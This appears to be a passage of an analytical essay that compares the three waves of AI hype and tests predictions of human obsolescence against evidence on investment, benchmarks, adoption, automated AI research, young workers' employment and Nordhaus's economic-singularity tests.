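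Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis draw very different conclusions from the same data. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off along an S-curve, but argues that a new technology then takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve. Neither camp has a good record with such curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, predicted that by 2025 progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

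According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate needs answers to three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. To answer the third, they compare the growth of innovations with that of bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold innovation back. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep the same pace.

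They are right that people bring such assumptions with them, but too pessimistic about what evidence can do. A philosopher may deny that a machine is truly intelligent and still agree that it does an accountant's job, which is what matters for the value of human labour. Forecasters can also test how far ahead they can predict by writing down predicted dates and checking the results. And Fisher and Severini ask too much of transformationalists when they say that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. A trend that levels off can still pass the human level first, so the forecaster only has to show that it won't level off below that point.

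Today's predictions therefore rest only partly on the same kind of evidence as the old ones. The evidence about what machines can already do is far better than anything Simon had, but predicting human-level AI still means extrapolating from tasks that machines do well to tasks that they don't.

### Investment and revenue

Money is the most visible difference between the waves. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at over $252 billion in 2024. Prices roughly tripled in between, so the real increase is about 80-fold. The two figures aren't fully comparable, partly because the later one includes purchases of whole companies, which change who owns an AI system without necessarily producing a better one. But no reasonable correction would remove the gap.

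Investment measures how much investors expect to earn. In the 1960s a few government agencies paid for most AI research, so laboratories had to persuade officials that spectacular success was near. Private investors now pay for most of it, and companies have the same reason to promise a great deal. The sum invested shows that companies persuaded investors, but judging by past waves, we should expect that whether or not the promises are sound.

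Revenue is better evidence, because customers pay for something they have tried. By the end of 2025, three leading AI companies were together earning roughly $30 billion a year, which shows that many people find the systems useful. It doesn't show that the systems are close to doing a whole job, since a customer may pay for a tool that saves her an hour a week. Some of the revenue also comes from start-ups spending their investors' money, and could disappear in a crash.

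Surveys of fund managers are evidence about value too. A manager who says AI shares are in a bubble means that their price is too high for the profits she expects. If investors buy shares in a company on the assumption that it will earn $100 billion a year, and it earns $40 billion, they may lose more than half their money, even though the product is good enough to earn that much. And if several companies built human-level AI at once, competition might push prices so low that none of them made much profit. Fund managers know more than most people about profits, but surveying them is a poor way to learn what the next model will be able to do.

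Senator cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function, and an MIT project, which found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Both figures can be true, because using a tool somewhere in a company is much easier than getting a measurable return from it. Pilots don't necessarily fail because of the technology. Expert-system projects also failed for reasons common to other software, and during that boom people often chose the technology before looking for a problem to solve with it.

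He sees three ways a boom can end. In *disillusionment*, expectations prove unrealistic and funding dries up, as it did with expert systems. In *realism*, people gradually learn what the technology is good for and the boom deflates without a crash. In *explosion*, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He hopes for realism and thinks it most likely, but doesn't rule out the others. A crash can also come before the transformation, as it did with the internet.

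The second wave's collapse is only a partial guide to what a crash would look like now. Makers of Lisp machines sold small numbers of computers to specialists, while today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and are used in ordinary data centres. Cheaper hardware would hurt the chip makers but make the models cheaper to run. Companies that sold expert-system tools also failed because customers had to supply the knowledge, at great expense. A language model comes with much general knowledge already in it. It could still fail to repay its cost, but probably for other reasons.

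### The three waves against the checks

The table applies the six checks to each wave as a whole, so there are exceptions to every entry.

| Check | First wave, about 1956 to 1973 | Second wave, about 1980 to 1988 | Third wave, from about 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people claimed | Human-level AI within about a generation, according to a few famous researchers | Mostly useful programs for narrow jobs | Useful products now, and human-level AI within years or decades |
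| How they showed it | Demonstrations on inputs the builders had chosen | Demonstrations, plus some systems in daily use | Some results that anyone can verify, such as machine-checked proofs, and others that depend on company records |
| What the tests measured | Few shared tests; researchers took chess and theorem-proving as signs of general ability | Few shared tests; MYCIN's trial covered only the quality of its advice | Many abilities, with faulty questions and leaked answers, but large gains on tests with different weaknesses |
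| Useful work | Very little outside laboratories | Real savings in a few narrow jobs, with high maintenance costs | Wide use, especially in programming, with much smaller gains in finished products than in code |
| Trends | Few measurements; the work of searching grew explosively with the size of the problem | Growth in computing power, which said little about expert systems | Steady growth on tasks a computer can grade; little data on very long tasks or those that need judgement |
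| Forecasters' record | Famous dates badly wrong; many colleagues more cautious | Few forecasts of human-level AI; some insiders warned of disappointment | Mixed over one to three years, with errors in both directions; unknown for human-level AI |

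## Do predictions of human obsolescence rest on better evidence?

People predicted the end of human work in all three waves. This claim is bolder than a forecast of human-level AI, because a machine that can do a job doesn't replace anyone until somebody sells it for less than a worker costs and employers choose to use it. Most of the earlier predictions left out these steps.

### Predictions from 1959 to 2016

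In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 13 to 30 years, as part of a larger prediction. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all of science and technology, and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". His range ended in 1989, and no such machine had been built. Good had only reasoning to support his argument, since no program of the time could design anything like itself.

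Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, doesn't predict obsolescence. Simon expected people and machines to divide the work by comparative advantage, so that "those tasks in which machines have relatively the least advantage will remain manual". People would keep jobs in rough and irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. He was wrong about the machines, which could do only a small part of human work by 1980. His list of jobs has proved much more accurate, although problem solving now looks less safe than he thought.

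In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery, was creating almost unlimited capacity to produce goods with less and less human labour. It predicted that wages would no longer reach enough people, and called on the government to guarantee everyone an income. American unemployment then fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. The group had mistaken a period of weak demand for a permanent change. A government commission concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not the need for human work.

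In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses had when farmers bought tractors. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The number of Americans with jobs has risen by more than half since 1983, but Leontief gave no date, so nobody can score his prediction. His comparison still shows that workers can become too expensive to keep even when there is work they could do.

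In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within perhaps a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical program to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each requires. They were estimating what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues estimated the high-risk share at 9%. They looked at the tasks that individual workers do, since these may differ between people with the same job title.

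Frey and Osborne's two decades aren't over, but American employment has grown by more than a tenth since 2013. Their ranking of jobs by risk of automation has also been a poor guide. They gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% chance of automation and software developers and writers about 4%. AI systems now write a great deal of software and prose, while people still drive nearly all trucks.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have passed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48%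 more than in 2015. Regulators had approved more than 700 AI models for radiology by then, so a shortage of software doesn't explain the continued demand for radiologists.

One reason is that radiologists spend only about 36% of their time reading images, according to a study Mousa cites. By Amdahl's law, software that read every image instantly and perfectly would make a radiologist only 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as fast. Hospitals have also ordered more scans as scanning became quicker. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That account is fair, but a medical student who followed his advice in 2016 would have missed out on a well-paid career.

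### Current predictions

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of young workers. He told the news site Axios that unemployment might reach 10% to 20%. The forecast is hard to refute because Amodei said only that this "could" happen, and losing half of entry-level office jobs would be far short of losing nearly all work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

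The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* goes much further. In it, junior programmers struggle to find work in late 2026, AI systems replace human programmers in March 2027 and take over AI research later that year, and AI-directed factories build large numbers of robots in 2028. The project presented this as one possible course of events, and by its own measure, events are already behind the scenario's schedule.

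Other forecasts cover only AI research. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* that he now believes he is living in the time when AI systems will automate AI research from end to end. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 60%.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most cautious and best documented statement. Its 22 authors include Hinton, his fellow neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI systems will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and that full automation of AI research within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. They don't predict that human labour will lose its value.

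The date comes from extending METR's time horizons. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon would reach about three weeks by mid-2028 at the slow long-run pace, nearly five working months at the pace measured since 2023, and more than four years at the faster pace since 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore need a trend faster than the long-run average to continue, though not the fastest one, and METR can't check horizons beyond 16 hours.

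Good described the same feedback loop in 1959. The new predictions are based partly on data he did not have, which measure how well machines do some of the work involved. How much these data strengthen the predictions depends on what else must be true for the predictions to be right.

### What human obsolescence requires

For human labour to have little market value, five things have to hold:

1. Machines can do nearly all tasks, including physical ones.
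2. They do them reliably enough that people needn't check or repair the results.
3. They cost less than people.
4. Employers adopt them.
5. No new work appears in which people are still worth paying.

Someone who gives each of these five items an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should put the whole claim at 0.8^5, or about 33%. Multiplying estimates made without that assumption will give too low an answer, because cheap and reliable machines make adoption much more likely.

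### Tasks and the physical world

The evidence that machines can do office tasks is far better than it was in earlier waves. Language models write software, prove theorems and complete some freelance projects to a professional standard. But they fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and checking their results takes up much of the time people save by using them. The first two requirements therefore hold for a growing set of digital tasks, but not yet for whole jobs.

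Many jobs aren't digital. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs, which pay 46% of wages, can be done entirely from home. By that estimate, more than half of wages go to jobs that require somebody to be present at least some of the time, and even a perfect digital worker couldn't fully do those jobs. Chan and colleagues allow for this, noting that a system might be superhuman at research but not at handling objects.

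Robots also have to be built. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms fixed to the floor. Factories installed 542,000 that year, a number that had barely changed since 2021. If installations doubled every year from then on, the world would pass a billion robots in 2034. Since a robot can work day and night, a billion might match the hours of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

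Output could grow faster than this if companies converted other factories, such as those of the car industry, which makes around 90 million vehicles a year. AI systems might also design robots that are easier to build. But nobody would convert a car factory until robots could do enough useful work to sell in the millions. A prediction that physical work will become obsolete before the mid-2030s therefore depends on a change in manufacturing that has not begun, and on this question today's forecasters have only a little more evidence than Simon had.

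### Cost and comparative advantage

Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. This compares models of equal ability, so it doesn't mean that the best models get cheaper. But a task that a model can do today will probably be very cheap to automate in a few years.

Some people argue that cheap machines can't make human labour worthless, because people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The first part of this reply is mistaken and the second is correct. Suppose an hour of machine time costs $1, and that a machine and a person can each write reports or do repairs:

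| | Reports per hour | Repairs per hour | Reports given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both repairs and reports. But it could write two reports in the time it takes to do one repair, while the person could write only half a report in the time she takes. She therefore has a *comparative advantage* in repairs, meaning that she gives up fewer reports to do each one. If machine time is limited, everyone gains when she does repairs and leaves the machine more time for reports.

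A machine that costs $1 an hour produces reports for 1 cent each and repairs for 2 cents each, and no customer will pay her more than those prices. Repairs are still her best choice, but they earn her only 8 cents an hour, compared with 2 cents for reports.

She would earn more if machine time were scarce. If customers bid the price of a machine hour up to *P* dollars, a repair costs *P*/50, and the four repairs she does in an hour earn her 0.08 × *P*. She would earn $20 an hour if a machine hour cost $250. But at that price, anyone who could supply one for $1 would build more machines, and the price would fall until something such as electricity or chips ran short. In 2025, the economist Pascual Restrepo derived the general result that once machines can do all the work that matters for growth, a person's wage depends on the value of the computing power needed to replace her.

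The question, then, is whether computing power would be scarce enough to protect wages. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could produce 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way. For comparison, the American labour force is about 170 million people. The calculation assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which may well be false. Even so, it offers little support for expecting a shortage of computing power to protect wages for long.

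Leontief's horses had a comparative advantage too. A farmer with a tractor could have found something for a horse to do, but a horse needs food and a stable, and its work was no longer worth what they cost. A person who earns 8 cents in an hour can buy four repairs or eight reports, more reports than she could write herself in that time. She may not be able to pay her rent, because machines don't create land. Very low wages would mean that workers were obsolete, but people wouldn't have to be poor, because unlike horses they can own machines and vote to tax them.

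Simon used comparative advantage correctly in 1960, to predict which jobs people would do. It doesn't predict what the jobs will pay.

### Slow and fast adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that all this will take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing better methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products as separate processes that move at different speeds. In their account, adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work.

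Electricity is their main example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not pass half until around 1920. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned shafts running through the building, and every machine had to stand near a shaft. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which often meant a new building and new training.

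Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and courts have good reasons to be careful. They also expect that as machines take over parts of jobs, more and more people will spend their time specifying, checking and controlling what AI systems do. So far, radiology and software have both changed in this way, and reviewing code has become a larger part of software work.

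One reply is that AI needs less new equipment than electricity did. A language model reaches an office over existing wires, and within about three years of ChatGPT's release, close to 50% of American workers used AI at work, including those who used it only a little. A second reply is that AI can help with its own adoption, such as by writing the software that connects a model to a company's records. If a model eventually worked like a remote employee, a firm could use it without reorganizing. A firm that refused to use it might also lose its customers to one that did. Fisher and Severini trace this argument about competition to the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who added it to the case for a technological "singularity" in 1993.

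History and the field trials of AI tools fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. But their argument is about systems that need human supervision. The delays they describe come largely from fitting a tool into human work, and some would shrink if the tool could do the whole job. Their argument is therefore strong for the next few years and weaker for a time when the first three requirements have been met.

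### AI research that speeds itself up

The slow case would also weaken if AI greatly sped up AI research. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, has clear measures of success, and takes place at companies that have the data and the motive to automate it.

Whether the feedback loop then accelerates depends on the *returns to research effort*, roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. Good ideas get harder to find, which lowers this number. If the number is above 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI.

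With an average of these estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The first would take about 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers. Their data also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so they may credit researchers with gains that came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues report these problems and others that would push the estimate up if corrected, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training.

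Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies another limit. Progress can't shoot up towards infinity unless the time needed to go once around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the calculation above, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, but a major training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without shooting up towards infinity, so the change could still be large.

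Predicting how automated AI research would affect other work takes a further step. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a whole economy in which higher output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and just 5% of the research in other fields. The simulation shows that the claim of explosive growth is coherent, but it isn't a measurement, and its result depends on automation advancing fast enough to get around the tasks that machines find hard. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

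### New work

Past predictions of obsolescence failed largely because people found new kinds of work. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60% of American workers were in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Cheaper production can also increase demand for existing work. *AI and the Futures of Work*, an essay by a futurist, cites Jevons' paradox as an example. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that people burned more coal after engines became more efficient, because they found more uses for it.

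This doesn't always happen. Suppose AI halves the human time needed for each report and the price halves too. If customers order three times as many reports, total human work rises by half. If they order only 1.5 times as many, it falls by a quarter.

It also depends on each report taking some human time. New jobs went to people in the past because machines could do only particular tasks, and people could learn others. A machine that can do nearly everything could probably do the new jobs too. Past experience is therefore good evidence only about machines that do part of a job.

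Some work would remain because customers want a person to do it. Computers have been better at chess than the best players for two decades, and people still pay to watch humans play. Parents may want a human teacher, and the law may require a human judge. Nobody knows how much of this work there would be, or how much people would pay for it. If goods became very cheap, people might spend most of their money on one another's company.

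### What has happened to young workers

If AI were starting to replace people, the change would probably appear first in hiring, since leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than dismissing someone. The most discussed evidence is the August 2026 edition of the Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and it ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

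Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of working alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses in the economy as a whole.

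Earlier editions gave 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing them with the new figure makes the rise look steeper than it was. Measured the new way, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has grown by four percentage points since.

The study describes a pattern but doesn't establish its cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the divergence shrinks when the researchers control for the education each job requires. It is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and it overrepresents large firms.

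Remote work is the main rival explanation. It makes new employees harder to train and supervise, so firms may prefer people with experience. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found that jobs suited to remote work are mostly the same jobs exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Because the two overlap so much, a study that includes only one of them will count the other's effect as part of it.

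They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a drop of 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires from jobs well below average exposure to jobs well above it. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a size that chance could explain. Simulations suggested that errors in measuring AI exposure would have to be implausibly large to produce this result.

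Other studies agree. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) attributes 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young American graduates to remote work. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

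Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work. The gap has also kept growing into 2026, long after the shift to working from home, and remote work doesn't obviously explain why it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. The two sides may disagree partly because they measure different things, since Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of new hires up to 2025 rather than the number of young people with jobs. Lambert and Schindler say they haven't ruled out large effects of AI. Remote work probably explains a good part of the decline up to 2025, and AI may explain more of what has happened since.

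The newest data are inconclusive. Fairlie and Wu used the US government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when most of them start looking for jobs. Their unemployment rate didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. The survey includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a moderate effect.

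Results from other countries conflict. *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (Bertheau, 2026) reports that in France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% since late 2022 in the jobs most exposed to AI, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports the opposite pattern in Canada, where the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over.

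Even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would be well below what Amodei described. If the gap grew by four points every eleven months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. The comparison is rough, because he was talking about all entry-level office jobs and the growth may not be steady. We would also expect an ordinary technology that does simple tasks to reduce hiring among beginners, so the slump is weak evidence on whether machines will go on to replace everyone else.

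### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking at the whole economy instead. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published in its final form in 2021, he asked what signs would appear in economic statistics if computers were about to make growth accelerate without limit. He set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

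His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else. People buy more computing as it gets cheaper. If it replaces other things easily, they buy so much more that its share of total spending rises, and computing eventually dominates the economy. If it replaces them poorly, its share falls, and growth depends on whatever remains scarce.

This implies trends that anyone can check in economic data. Before a singularity, productivity growth should speed up, and capital owners' share of income should climb towards 100%. Capital should grow faster than output, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Nordhaus found that most of his tests failed on American data. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that he concluded a singularity was not near and would be many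 decades away.

His data predate the current systems, and one of the signs has since become much stronger. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are spending a larger fraction of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But the companies are spending this money because they expect growth. American output per hour grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, about as fast as in the 1950s and 1960s.

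A rising capital share wouldn't by itself mean people were becoming obsolete. In a standard model where growth comes from adding capital, wages are proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is 2 and output per worker grows 100-fold, wages grow tenfold, although labour's share of income falls to a tenth of what it was. Wages stop rising with output only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, as in the example of reports and repairs.

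Tests of this kind can show that an explosion hasn't begun, but they also give late warning. If the 17-month calculation were right, most of the acceleration could happen between one set of annual statistics and the next. The most specific sign of obsolescence would be fast-rising output combined with falling pay for people whose work machines can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at base pay and found that employers had adjusted by hiring fewer young people, not by paying them less.
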